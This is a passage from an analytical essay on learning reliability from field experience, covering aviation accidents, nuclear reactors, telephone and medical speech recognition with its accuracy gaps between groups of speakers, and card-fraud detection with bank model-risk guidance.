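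Tests missed another failure mode in the Boeing 737. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines 737 lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage over Hawaii, and a flight attendant died. Boeing had divided the metal skin into small panels with straps meant to stop a tear from spreading, and had allowed for tears of up to 40 inches. Its engineers had also put a section of fuselage through 150,000 pressure cycles, twice the number planned for the aircraft's life, without producing a major crack.

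But that section was new, dry and properly glued. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, and faulty bonding had let salt water seep between its metal sheets. Tiny cracks around a row of rivets suddenly joined into one too long for the straps to stop. Engineers then revised their theories of metal fatigue and their approach to maintenance, and Downer knew of no similar accident in the next two decades.

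Other aircraft of that design and age would probably have failed in the same way, which is why the investigation was so useful. Downer contrasts such failures with what the sociologist Charles Perrow called "normal accidents", in which several trivial faults coincide. Perrow's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which involved a blocked filter, closed valves and a tag that hid a warning light. The same combination may never occur again, so a record of it does little to prevent later accidents. Learning from failures works best when a few causes account for most of them.

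The aviation industry keeps its lessons in something close to a catalogue of failure modes. Boeing records what it learns from aircraft in service in *Design Objectives and Criteria*, which its engineers consult when they plan a new airliner. The FAA's *Transport Airplane*, a public library of accidents, groups accidents by common themes. Many of the lessons are very specific, such as how metal cracks between certain arrangements of rivets in damp, salty air, and a new design can make such lessons worthless.

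Manufacturers therefore have a reason to change designs slowly, even at a commercial cost. Fly-by-wire controls, which send a pilot's commands as electronic signals, and composite materials both promised to save weight and fuel. Manufacturers still waited to adopt them until military aircraft had used them for decades. Replacing aluminium with composites also meant giving up much of what engineers had learned about how aluminium ages and how to inspect and repair it.

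### Concorde's short record

Concorde, the supersonic airliner that carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, departed from the standard design in many ways at once. Flying at twice the speed of sound required a different wing, which made the aircraft land at a steep angle. The steep landing required unusual landing gear and a nose that moved out of the pilots' view. The heat of supersonic flight required special alloys, and the high cruising altitude put new demands on the pressurised cabin. Only 14 Concordes entered service.

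Downer says Concorde had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, and the Boeing 737 made about 232 million flights over the same period. Both flight counts appear to be wrong. British Airways' *Celebrating Concorde* gives just under 50,000 flights for that airline's aircraft alone, and the Concorde that crashed belonged to Air France. The 737 figure would be more than half of all flights by Western-built jets from 1959 to the end of 2003. Dividing hull losses by the loss rates in Boeing's 2004 summary gives better estimates of the number of flights.

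| Aircraft | Hull losses to the end of 2003 | Losses per million departures | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737-100 and -200 | 72 | 1.33 | about 54 million |
| 737-300, -400 and -500 | 17 | 0.37 | about 46 million |
| Concorde | 1 | 11.36 | about 88,000 |
| All Western-built jets | 707 | 1.65 | 430 million |

The method cannot estimate how many flights the newest 737s made, because they had not yet had a hull loss, but the older ones made about 100 million. Concorde's loss rate was about nine times that of the earliest 737s and about thirty times that of the next series. Downer's conclusion that Concorde was roughly ten times less reliable than conventional airliners therefore still holds after the correction.

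It rests on a single crash, however. If Concorde had been exactly as safe as the earliest 737s, it would still have had about an 11% chance of at least one loss in 88,000 flights. At the loss rate of the next series, the chance would have been about 3%.

The cause of the crash also complicates the argument. According to *Recommendations*, by the French accident investigators BEA, a tyre burst during take-off from Paris in July 2000, probably after running over a piece of metal, and damaged the aircraft's structure and systems. But Himal Southasian's *The Concorde and the nuclear reactor* reports that tyres had blown out on take-off four times between 1979 and 1981, so operators had known for about twenty years that tyres could burst on take-off. More flights might have shown them how bad the consequences could be, but the crash happened at least partly because they failed to act on what they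 already knew.

### Why reactors have no comparable record

About 400 commercial reactors were running in 2011, before the accident at Fukushima. Even if all of them had run since the mid-1950s without an accident, they would have accumulated only about 200 million hours of operation, far too few to demonstrate the reliability that regulators expect.

Reactors also differ from one another much more than airliners do. Some use pressurised water as a coolant, others boiling water or gas, and each type has gone through several generations. Builders adapt each plant to local conditions, such as the risk of earthquakes and floods. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts repeatedly said that those designs had little bearing on the safety of other plants. Downer replies that, if so, one plant's accident-free years are not good evidence of another's safety either.

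Some lessons do carry over. For example, designers are now unlikely to put all of a plant's backup generators underground. But such lessons are fewer and more general than those from aviation, and reactor designers have to rely more heavily on tests and models. Downer infers that reactors should be less reliable than airliners.

The accident rates do not clearly support that inference. He cites estimates of one serious meltdown in every 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years, or one in about 11 to 32 million hours of operation. The rough estimate above for hull losses caused by the aircraft itself, one in 18 million hours, falls within this range. A meltdown can do far more damage than a plane crash, and there have been too few meltdowns to measure the rate well. The main case against reactors is therefore that nobody can know how reliable they are, because they are so few and so varied.

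Leveson, Dulac and colleagues write in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the United States historically mandated one basic reactor design, while other countries did not. If so, experience with one American reactor may have been more applicable to the others than Downer's worldwide comparison suggests, though American operators would have had even fewer operating hours to learn from.

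### Organisation as a rival explanation

Three technologies are too few to separate the effects of the factors in Downer's explanation. Ordinary airliners have had heavy use, careful investigation and slowly changing designs together, while Concorde and reactors have had neither heavy use nor a stable design. Isolating the effect of stability would require a heavily used technology whose design changes often. Military aircraft come closer to this, and Downer describes them as orders of magnitude less reliable than civil ones. But air forces also accept much more risk in return for performance, so the difference in reliability may not be due to frequent redesign.

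Good organisation might explain aviation's success instead. From the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers studied what they called high-reliability organisations, including air traffic control centres and aircraft carrier crews. They found that these organisations prioritised safety, paid close attention to small problems and let people with direct knowledge make decisions in a crisis. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. If such habits produce safety by themselves, operators of a fast-changing technology could adopt them and be just as safe.

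Leveson and colleagues doubt that the research shows this. The researchers chose organisations with good safety records, so they could not tell whether the habits caused the records. The crews also worked in favourable conditions, since they knew their technology almost completely and in peacetime could postpone flying in bad weather. When Leveson and colleagues wrote, American air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for 30 years, and aircraft carriers had seen only a few major changes in about 75 years. This research therefore offers little evidence that good habits can replace a stable design.

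Organisation does help explain how well people use their experience. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight, apparently because someone had left out its bolts. Downer argues in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that an experienced manufacturer should easily have prevented this, and he takes it as a sign that the company's culture had declined. He also argues that no regulator can fully enforce the habits that made airliners reliable, because they depend on managers who will pay for investigations and give up attractive innovations.

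His account covers only part of aviation safety. Of the 136 hull losses with an established cause between 1994 and 2003, investigators attributed 84 mainly to the flight crew. Better training and procedures could have reduced those losses even if engineers had learned nothing new about aircraft.

### The 737 MAX and the meaning of a stable design

Boeing has revised the 737 several times since the 1960s. According to Boeing's 2026 summary, the fatal loss rate fell with each new series until the MAX.

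| 737 series, in order of introduction | Hull losses with deaths, to the end of 2025 | Per million departures |
|---|---|---|
| -100 and -200 | 51 | 0.87 |
| -300, -400 and -500 | 21 | 0.27 |
| -600 to -900 | 11 | 0.08 |
| MAX | 2 | 0.27 |

Flying in general became safer over this period, so the design changes cannot explain all of the early improvement. But newer jets also had fewer accidents per departure than older ones flying in the same years. Between 1992 and 2001, current types had 1.5 accidents per million departures and the second generation of jets had 2.8, according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2002). Different airlines may have flown the older aircraft, in harder conditions, but a design that is stable in Downer's sense can clearly still improve from one version to the next.

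For the MAX, Boeing chose larger engines that used less fuel. The 737 sits low to the ground, so the engines had to go further forward on the wings, which made the nose pitch up at certain stages of flight. Boeing added software called MCAS to correct this. The University of Michigan's *Boeing 737 MAX* explains that the approval process was more relaxed for existing technology, on the assumption that new 737s were largely the same as approved ones.

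One MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019. In both crashes, MCAS appears to have pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor data, and most pilots did not know the software existed. As with the Comet, the authorities grounded the aircraft only after a second crash.

Two losses alone are too few to prove much. At the previous series' rate, there would be about an 11% chance of at least two fatal losses in the roughly 7.4 million flights the MAX had made by the end of 2025. The evidence that the new design was at fault comes mainly from what the crashes had in common and when they happened. Both occurred within two years of the aircraft's entry into service, and no MAX has been lost since it returned to service.

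The MAX kept most of the old airframe, but the old airframe's record contained nothing about MCAS. That record also described how parts interacted in earlier 737s, and moving the engines changed those interactions. Leveson and colleagues describe such an interaction in the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed although its parts worked as specified. Its legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, which was normal, but the software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines too early. Counting the changed parts is therefore a poor way to measure how far a design has changed.

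Downer offers no precise measure of design stability. He treats composites as a cautious step because military aircraft had already used them, but he cites research in which many aviation engineers called the move radical. Boeing's largely composite 787 has no hull losses in the company's count, which leaves out the Air India crash of June 2025 because investigators had not determined its cause. A judgement of stability is useful only if it comes before the results. Otherwise people could call a change small if it turns out well and radical if it ends in a crash, and no result could count against the theory.

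One way to make it is to go through the catalogue and ask, for each failure mode, whether its trigger can still occur, whether it would still cause a failure by the same mechanism, and whether the countermeasure would still work. The lesson from Aloha about cracks along a row of rivets applies to another riveted aluminium fuselage, but perhaps not to a composite one. Engineers then have to look for failure modes that the change itself could create, since these won't be in the catalogue. They have to repeat this work with every substantial redesign. That is a heavier burden for general-purpose AI models, because developers replace them far more often than manufacturers replace airliners.

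## The field record of speech recognition

Speech recognisers on telephone lines failed far more often than airliners, and most failures delayed a caller by only a few seconds. So telephone companies could study many failures without waiting for a disaster. In 1990 the French telecommunications laboratory CNET recorded 340 calls to an experimental information line for the town of Lannion. The line recognised 21 words. Gagnoulet and Sorin report in *Field Test Evaluations and Optimization of Speaker Independent Speech Recognition* that about 45% of the roughly 4,600 inputs were unusable, despite clear instructions to callers. These inputs were either noise or words that the line did not accept.

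### Word error rate

To measure a recogniser, engineers compare its output with a careful human transcript and count three kinds of error. In a substitution, the recogniser replaces one word with another. In a deletion it leaves a word out, and in an insertion it adds a word that nobody said. If there are $S$ substitutions, $D$ deletions and $I$ insertions, and the person said $N$ words, the word error rate is

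$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose a doctor dictates "she has no pain in the left knee today" and the recogniser returns "she has pain in the left need to today". It deleted "no", substituted "need" for "knee" and inserted "to". That makes three errors in nine spoken words, or a word error rate of 33%. The measure counts all three equally, although the missing "no" reverses the meaning and a reader would probably notice the other two.

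A low error rate per word can still be too high for the task. In *Applications of Speech Recognition in the Area of Telecommunications*, Rabiner warned against building a service for spoken credit card numbers until recognisers got fewer than 0.5% of digits wrong. At 0.5%, about 8% of 16-digit numbers would contain a mistake if errors were independent (1 − 0.995^16). Rabiner estimated 10% or more.

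### What real callers did

Developers usually trained and tested recognisers on volunteers who knew they were taking part in a recording session. Spitz's group at NYNEX trained a recogniser on volunteers reading out 15 city names. It correctly recognised 95.9% of the names in other volunteer recordings, but only 52.0% in recordings of people calling directory assistance. The researchers used only replies that consisted of a city name alone, so extra words cannot explain the gap.

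Most of the gap came from differences in silence between the volunteers' recordings and real calls. The volunteers had a limited time to speak before the next prompt, and the researchers had trimmed their recordings. Real callers paused for varying lengths of time before answering. When the researchers replaced only the recogniser's model of silence with one trained on real callers, accuracy rose to 82%. Training the whole recogniser on real callers raised it to 87.7%. Nobody could have found this failure mode by studying the volunteers alone. The result is also good evidence that field knowledge itself improved these systems, since the recogniser's design stayed the same throughout.

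Services that did similar work failed in different ways. Extra words were common enough in AT&T's trials to require word spotting. In the French trials, fewer than 5% of speech inputs contained hesitations or extra words, which Gagnoulet and Sorin attribute to the design of the dialogue.

Callers also brought habits from ordinary conversation. *User Interfaces for Voice Applications* (Kamm, 1994) cites a study of a system that required a pause after each digit of a telephone number. Of the customers who gave a seven-digit number, 35% ran the digits together. On an early collect-call service, many people answered during a brief pause in the recorded question, before the recogniser was ready. The designers shortened the pause, and more people waited. Avaya later advised including a pause, but for recognisers that could accept speech while the recording played, so the right countermeasure depended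 on the system's design.

Callers used the services differently as they gained experience. Spitz's group saw very few callers interrupt a recording, but all the callers were first-time users, and the group expected interruptions to increase. CNET found that regular callers to the Lannion line benefited greatly from being able to speak over messages they already knew.

### Countermeasures and their costs

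Most countermeasures left some difficulty behind or created a new one.

| Problem | Countermeasure | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Callers put the expected word inside a phrase | Word spotting | Some replies contain no key word, such as "She's not here" |
| Callers use a synonym | A wider vocabulary | The recogniser has more words to confuse |
| Callers speak over the recording | Barge-in, which lets the recogniser work while the recording plays | The reply may belong to the previous question |
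| Callers are in noisy places or say something irrelevant | A confidence threshold, below which the system rejects the input | The system also rejects some valid answers |
| The recogniser is unsure of a word | A confirmation question | Calls take longer, and some callers repeat the word in place of "yes" or "no" |
| Repeated attempts fail | Transfer to an operator | The company still needs staff |

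The simplest countermeasure was to change the question, as in NYNEX's yes-or-no trial. Kamm reports a similar improvement in a study by the research company Bellcore, but irrelevant replies stayed at about 10% however the question was worded, so the system still needed a way to reject them. In another NYNEX trial, 19.2% of callers who heard a greeting explaining the automatic service said something other than plain digits, compared with 4.9% of those who did not hear it. Spitz's group had expected the greeting to make callers cooperate better.

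Raising a speech recogniser's confidence threshold makes it accept fewer wrong results but reject more correct ones. The Lannion line rejected 82% of unusable inputs, but also about 10% of valid words. The NYNEX service that asked callers which number they had dialled was stricter. It accepted a result only if it had seven digits, a high enough confidence score and a valid code for the local exchange. In a sample of 881 recordings that held only digits, 282 results passed these checks, and 91.5% of them were right. The checks cut the number of wrong results from about 450 to 24, but also discarded about 170 correct ones.

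Designers could skip confirmation where a mistake did little harm. Kamm describes a stock-price line that read out the price of the best-matching stock and let the caller say "incorrect stock". A voice dialler needs more caution, because the customer may have to pay for a call to the wrong person. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that callers using AT&T's operator services could say "operator" at any time, and that a human would also step in if they seemed to be having trouble.

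These checks could make a service much more reliable than its recogniser. After CNET added barge-in and confirmation questions to the Lannion line, callers failed to get the information they wanted less than 10% of the time, even though the recogniser got 12.2% of valid words wrong and nearly half of all inputs were not valid.

Fixes sometimes made a system worse at something else. When CNET's researchers added recordings of real callers to the training data, the word error rate on real callers fell from 5.8% to 3.9%, but the rate on volunteers rose from 2.3% to 3.6%. They could accept this because the volunteers were not the customers, but a developer whose system serves many kinds of user would find such a trade-off harder to accept.

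The lessons also did not always carry over to the next product. A commercial horoscope line opened in France in 1990 with the same basic recognition technology as the Lannion line. It got 27.1% of valid words wrong, although it only had to distinguish the 12 signs of the zodiac. Gagnoulet and Sorin blame simpler word models, training on only 150 speakers, and a cut-down version of the method that removes the recording's own sound from the line.

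### Call volumes and success rates

By the early 1990s, telephone companies were using these systems on a large scale. Wilpon gives figures for the services in Japan and Spain and on AT&T's American network, and *The VOIS project in retrospect* (Ortel and Yashchin, 1993) does the same for NYNEX.

| Service | Use | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| NTT, bank information, Japan, from 1981 | 360 million calls a year, with about a quarter of customers choosing speech | 96.5% recognition accuracy |
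| AT&T, operator services, United States | An estimated 1 billion automated calls a year by the end of 1993 | About 95% of candidate calls automated in field trials |
| AT&T and Telefónica, spoken menus, Spain, from 1991 | No volume given | 98% accuracy on single words; at least 95% expected on all replies |
| NYNEX, number identification, New England, from 1990 | About 9 million calls in three years | Calls reaching operators cut by 85% |

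The percentages measure different things. A recogniser can identify a word correctly in a call that later fails. NYNEX's 85% includes callers who keyed in the number, and only 45% of the calls its service automated involved speech recognition.

A telephone service in Spain recognised the spoken words for one, two and three because fewer than 5% of the country's telephones could send the tones that menus normally required. *Automatic speech recognition in the Spanish telephone network* (Thomson, Wilpon and colleagues, 1991) reports that problems in the field led to word spotting and other improvements.

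By contrast, Ortel and Yashchin report that the effectiveness of NYNEX's service stayed essentially the same over the three years and 9 million calls. They analysed recordings made after the launch and found ways to change the acceptance checks so the system could handle more calls. By then, the company had almost phased out the old telephone exchanges that needed the service. What the engineers learned from heavy use could help callers only if someone changed the system while it was still in use.

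### Human review of medical dictation

Mistakes in medical dictation can injure patients, so hospitals could not accept a few errors per hundred words, and many relied on people to correct the recogniser's output. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) followed 217 notes by 144 doctors at two American health organisations. A professional transcriptionist edited each note, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared every version with their own transcript of the recording. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone read the note and so affect the patient's care, including indirectly through billing or a lawsuit.

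| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors in all notes | Notes with at least one such error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser's output | 7.4 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 14.7% |
| After the doctor signed | 0.3 | 21 | 7.8% |

The recogniser recorded a 17-year-old patient as 70 and inserted "no" before "distal biliary obstruction", a blockage of the bile duct. The second error left a fluent sentence that would not alert a reader who had not heard the recording. The transcriptionists, who had the recording, removed about 91% of the clinically significant errors. The final rate of 0.3 errors per 100 words was slightly lower than the 0.45 the same research group had earlier found in typed notes. With human review, dictation was about as accurate as typing, although the recogniser alone was far worse.

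Doctors were a weaker check than transcriptionists, removing about half of the clinically significant errors that reached them. They signed 16 notes that still contained the marks transcriptionists use for words they cannot make out. Many hospitals were moving to systems without transcriptionists, in which doctors correct the text themselves. If doctors working alone had removed only half of the recogniser's original 468 significant errors, 234 would have remained instead of 21. They might well catch more when the text contains more obvious mistakes, but Zhou and colleagues warn that doctors are short of time and often review notes superficially.

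Even trained reviewers miss errors. Two of the researchers' annotators independently checked 33 of the note versions. Together they found 329 errors, but only 171 were found by both. Most of the errors that only one annotator found were minor, though about a fifth involved clinical information.

### Accuracy gaps between groups of speakers

None of these records shows how well recognisers worked for different groups of people. In 2017, researchers published tests of YouTube's captions and Microsoft's Bing recogniser by speakers' dialect and race, but no one published a comparison of the leading companies' systems until 2020. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and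 19% for white speakers. Every system had a large gap. Microsoft's, the most accurate overall, had error rates of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, while Apple's, the least accurate, had rates of 45% and 23%.

The difference was greatest among the worst transcripts. If a word error rate above 50% makes a transcript useless, 23% of the recordings of Black speakers produced useless transcripts, compared with 1.6% of those of white speakers.

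Koenecke and colleagues then looked for the cause of the gap. The systems' vocabularies contained 98 to 99% of the words either group used, so missing words could not explain it. On short phrases with identical wording, error rates for Black speakers were still about twice as high. This points to the part of the recogniser that matches sounds to words, and the researchers think companies had probably trained it on too few recordings of Black speakers.

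The white speakers all came from California and the Black speakers from the eastern United States, so regional accents may account for some of the difference. But error rates for Black speakers in Rochester, New York, who used few features of African American Vernacular English, were close to those for the white speakers. Errors increased with the number of these features, which suggests that dialect was the main trigger.

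An average error rate can hide a gap this large. If Black speakers made up 10% of a service's users (an invented share) and the error rates matched the study's, the overall rate would be 0.9 × 19% + 0.1 × 35%, or 20.6%. A company that saw this figure would have little reason to suspect that one group's rate was almost double the other's.

*Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. The researchers tested six commercial services on 321 people with aphasia and 216 without. On every service, error rates were 6 to 10 percentage points higher for people with aphasia. Rev AI, the most accurate, had an error rate of 12% for people with aphasia and 6% for those without. The transcripts date from October 2023, so the figures describe systems that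 companies have since updated or replaced.

Error rates varied with the type of aphasia, averaging about 12% for people with anomic aphasia, a mild form, and 31% for those with global aphasia, the most severe. OpenAI's Whisper ranked third of the six services for anomic aphasia and last for global aphasia, although only 12 participants had the global form. A buyer who relied on the overall ranking could therefore choose a service that works poorly for people with the most severe aphasia.

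In this audit, Microsoft's default setting stopped transcribing during the long pauses typical of aphasia, so Mei and colleagues had to switch to another setting. The industry had known for decades that silence could cause failures. In 1991, Spitz's group traced most of their recogniser's trouble to pauses.

Mei and colleagues also found that the same speech can have more than one correct transcript. If someone says "he he wanted to", a transcript can keep the repetition or remove it. Whisper was significantly more accurate than Amazon's service when the researchers kept such details, and significantly less accurate when they removed them. All six people with aphasia who gave a preference wanted the cleanest version, though a speech therapist tracking a patient's recovery might need every repetition.

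### Failures that an operator's records miss

Success rates usually leave out people who give up early. *The money talks interactive speech technology assessment* (Springer, Basson and colleagues, 1995) reports that 85.5% of callers who engaged with a spoken financial service in a trial completed at least one task. That percentage excludes callers who did not engage, and there can be many of them. In Spitz's directory assistance trial, between 14% and 23% of callers said nothing after a recorded request for a city.

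Kamm reproduces a call to an early system that checked authorisation codes for long-distance calls. The caller read out her code without pausing between digits, which the system could not handle. It prompted her to repeat the code, responded with "four", and prompted her again. She asked how many times it wanted her to repeat it, and hung up. Without a recording, the company would know only that the call had ended early, not whether the system had failed or she had changed her mind.

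If such people stop calling, the recorded failure rate can fall without the recogniser getting better for anyone. A service might fail 5% of the time for 900 callers and 40% of the time for another 100, which gives an overall failure rate of 8.5%. If half of the second group stop calling, the rate drops to 6.8%.

Other people keep using speech recognition and adapt to it. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 African American users of voice technology to keep diaries for two weeks, and 28 said they changed the way they spoke so that the technology would recognise it. The proportion among all users may be much lower, because the researchers chose people who already blamed recognition errors on the way they spoke. When someone succeeds only by changing how they speak, the system still logs a success. Some participants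 gave up on speech and did the task by hand. Five attributed the errors to their own way of speaking, which gave them little reason to report a fault.

Asking customers if they are satisfied may not reveal the problem either. Mei and colleagues surveyed seven people with aphasia, and five said that speech recognition worked "moderately well" for them and one "very well". To find gaps in performance, companies need reliable transcripts and recordings from people who may not be their customers. Koenecke and colleagues urge developers to test for these gaps regularly and publish the results. Someone still has to decide which groups to compare. A test that treated everyone with aphasia as one group would have missed the difference between 12% and 31%.

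## The field record of fraud detection

A bank usually learns about a fraudulent card payment, because the customer sees it on a statement and wants the money back. This gives banks a steady supply of corrections that most telephone services lacked, since a telephone company may never learn that a caller hung up because the speech recogniser failed. But banks also face criminals, who look for payments the system will miss and change their methods once the bank detects them.

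### From payment to confirmed label

The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes five layers of control. When someone pays by card, the terminal makes basic checks, such as whether the PIN is correct, and fixed rules block payments that are plainly suspicious. Both steps take milliseconds and come before the bank authorises the payment. Moments later, scoring rules and a model trained on past payments rate how suspicious the payment looks, and the bank can block the card to prevent further fraud. Human investigators are the last layer.

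In *Statistical Fraud Detection*, Bolton and Hand (2002) call the rating a suspicion score. A high score means a payment resembles earlier frauds or departs from the norm. Thieves often buy jewellery or many small electrical items, for example, because these are easy to resell. Some customers use one card only for petrol, so any other purchase on that card is unusual.

The highest scores become alerts. An investigator looks into an alert, often by contacting the customer, and records whether the payment was fraudulent or genuine. Engineers use this record as a label when they measure and retrain the model. Most payments never cause an alert and get their labels later. If a customer disputes one, the bank may reverse it, which is called a chargeback. If nobody complains, the bank eventually treats the payment as genuine.

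The feedback loop in fraud detection reveals false alarms when customers confirm that flagged payments were legitimate, and it reveals missed fraud through chargebacks.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a detector catches 90% of frauds but also flags 1% of genuine payments. For a million payments, the result is:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
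| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Genuine | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All payments | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 alerts, or about 8%, are frauds. If a share $\pi$ of payments is fraudulent, and the detector flags a fraction $r$ of frauds and a fraction $f$ of genuine payments, the share of alerts that are frauds is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The false-alarm rate $f$ is small, but it applies to 999 times as many payments as $r$ does. Bolton and Hand calculate that even if a system classifies 99% of frauds and 99% of genuine payments correctly, only about nine in every 100 alerts will be frauds.

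Overall accuracy is a useless measure here. The detector in the example classifies 99.0% of payments correctly, while one that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% correctly.

The share of true alerts also depends on the earlier layers. Bolton and Hand cite a card database in which 0.2% of transactions were fraudulent until a conventional detection system reduced the share to 0.1%. If the detector in the example received payments with 0.2% fraud, about 15% of its alerts would be true. At 0.1%, the figure would fall to 8%. Improving an early layer can therefore make an unchanged later layer look worse.

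Checking each alert also takes time. If an average fraud costs the bank £10, a figure Bolton and Hand use for illustration, checking the alerts in the example pays only if each check costs less than about 83p. The bank can spend more per check if it also prevents further frauds on the same card. A bank can decide how many alerts its investigators have time to check, then try to include as many frauds as possible among them.

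Treating the customers behind the 9,990 false alarms as suspects damages the bank's relationship with them. Some of these errors may also go unrecorded. If a rule refuses a genuine payment outright, the customer may use another card, and the bank may never find out that the rule was wrong.

### Late, missing and wrong labels

Investigators' labels arrive quickly, but they cover only a few payments, all of which the current model rated as suspicious. A new kind of fraud that gets low scores will not reach an investigator. The bank has to wait for customers to report it, and the delay depends on the crime. A thief with a stolen card spends as much as possible before the owner notices. Someone who obtained a card with false details is in less of a hurry, and the bank may suspect nothing until repayments are due. In money laundering, it can take years to establish that a transfer was illegal.

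Customers also miss some frauds. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that some people rarely check their card statements, which makes the labels less accurate. Of the 100 frauds that the detector in the example missed, customers might overlook 20. The bank would then believe that it had caught 900 of 980 frauds, or 92%, and the next model would learn from 20 frauds labelled as genuine payments.

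In *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (2015), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues trained one classifier on investigators' answers and another on the delayed labels, then combined the results. In tests on real card payments, this substantially increased the share of alerts that were frauds. It probably helped because investigators' answers are recent but few, so they have little influence when engineers mix them with many more old labels. The gain came from better use of answers the bank already had, which is good evidence that the loop itself can improve detection.

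*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system with the same two parts and adds active learning, choosing cases to check partly for how useful the results will be in training the model. This can reveal errors that investigators would miss if they always checked the highest-scoring payments. But checking uncertain payments leaves fewer checks for more suspicious ones, so the bank may catch less fraud now in order to catch more later.

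### Customers change and criminals adapt

Experience with card payments becomes less relevant over time, a process called drift. Some of this is innocent, because customers gradually change what they buy and where. Lucas's dissertation on card fraud measured how much the data shifted from day to day and found that certain periods of the calendar had different properties. A bank can prepare for changes that recur every year. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, showed the effects of drift and of the rarity of fraud in more than 75 million transactions from three years.

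Criminals cause a more difficult kind of drift, because they respond to countermeasures. From 1970, American banks had to report currency transactions of more than $10,000 to the authorities. Money launderers began splitting large sums into smaller deposits at different banks. The United States made this illegal, and a bank can look for it by adding up the amounts entering an account over a short period. Launderers who used several banks were harder to catch this way, because banks did not share their data. Bolton and Hand mention the pessimistic view that the authorities catch only incompetent launderers. If so, a model trained on known cases mostly learns how incompetent launderers behave.

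Old entries in the catalogue remain useful because new criminals keep appearing, and many of them do not know the methods that caught their predecessors. Banks therefore need the old checks as well as the new ones. The catalogue keeps growing, but it never covers everything that criminals are currently trying.

A simple model shows how this changes the mathematics of learning from use. Suppose criminals introduce $a$ new schemes a month, and each works for an average of $W$ months before the bank can stop it. If both figures stay steady, the average number of working schemes at any time is

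$$U = aW$$

In an invented example, criminals introduce four new schemes a month and each lasts six weeks, so about six are working at any time. Bishop and Bloomfield's limit falls as people use a program more, but $U$ stays at six however many payments the bank handles, unless the extra experience helps it react faster. If the bank halves its reaction time, $U$ falls to three, provided criminals do not respond by inventing schemes more quickly. A narrow task can therefore have a growing number of failure modes, and the bank's speed of learning matters more than the length of its record.

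Secrecy slows learning across the industry. Airlines and manufacturers can study one another's accidents, but publishing how a bank detects fraud would help criminals avoid detection. Bolton and Hand report that companies withheld data and often censored results. In a 2014 paper written from the practitioner's perspective, Dal Pozzolo and co-authors found that confidentiality left many questions about the best methods unanswered. Outsiders can rarely check how complete a bank's catalogue is.

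Total losses are also poor evidence of how well detection works. Card fraud losses in the United Kingdom rose from £122 million in 1997 to £293 million in 2000. The detectors may have become worse, but people may also have used cards more, or criminals may have made more attempts. To separate these explanations, one would need to know how much fraud the banks stopped as well as how much they missed.

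### How banks turned experience into rules

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risks of relying on models, known to banks as SR 11-7. It covered models for lending, pricing and other purposes as well as fraud, so it drew on much wider experience than card payments. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank regulator, adopted it in 2017. Insurers, asset managers and financial technology companies also used it as a standard, according to RiskTemplate (2026), a site for risk managers.

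Under the guidance, banks were to keep an inventory of their models, with each model's purpose and limitations. They were also to carry out outcomes analysis, which compares a model's output with what happened. One form is back-testing, in which analysts run a model on a past period that its developers did not use to build it. Banks were to monitor models in use, since customers and markets change. They were also to have people independent of the developers validate the models. To provide what the guidance called "effective challenge", these reviewers needed enough knowledge to find weaknesses and enough influence to get them corrected.

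These practices make it easier to learn from use. Monitoring can reveal that the usage profile has changed, and independent reviewers may notice failures that the developers missed or preferred to ignore. But outcomes analysis depends on the quality of the labels. A back-test cannot show whether a fraud rule was right to refuse a payment if nobody found out whether the payment was genuine.

On 17 April 2026, the three regulators replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps validation, monitoring and outcomes analysis, but lets banks adapt them to their own risks. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise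 a bank for not following it.

The regulators' definition of a model includes complex methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories, but excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that don't apply such theories. A trained fraud detector therefore counts as a model, while a simple blocking rule may not, even though both can block a genuine payment.

The regulators also left out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. They called both "novel and rapidly evolving" and planned to ask for information on how banks use them. Many general-purpose models therefore fall outside the rules that banks developed for narrower ones. The old methods may still work for general-purpose models, but the regulators were not ready to say how to apply them.

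### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

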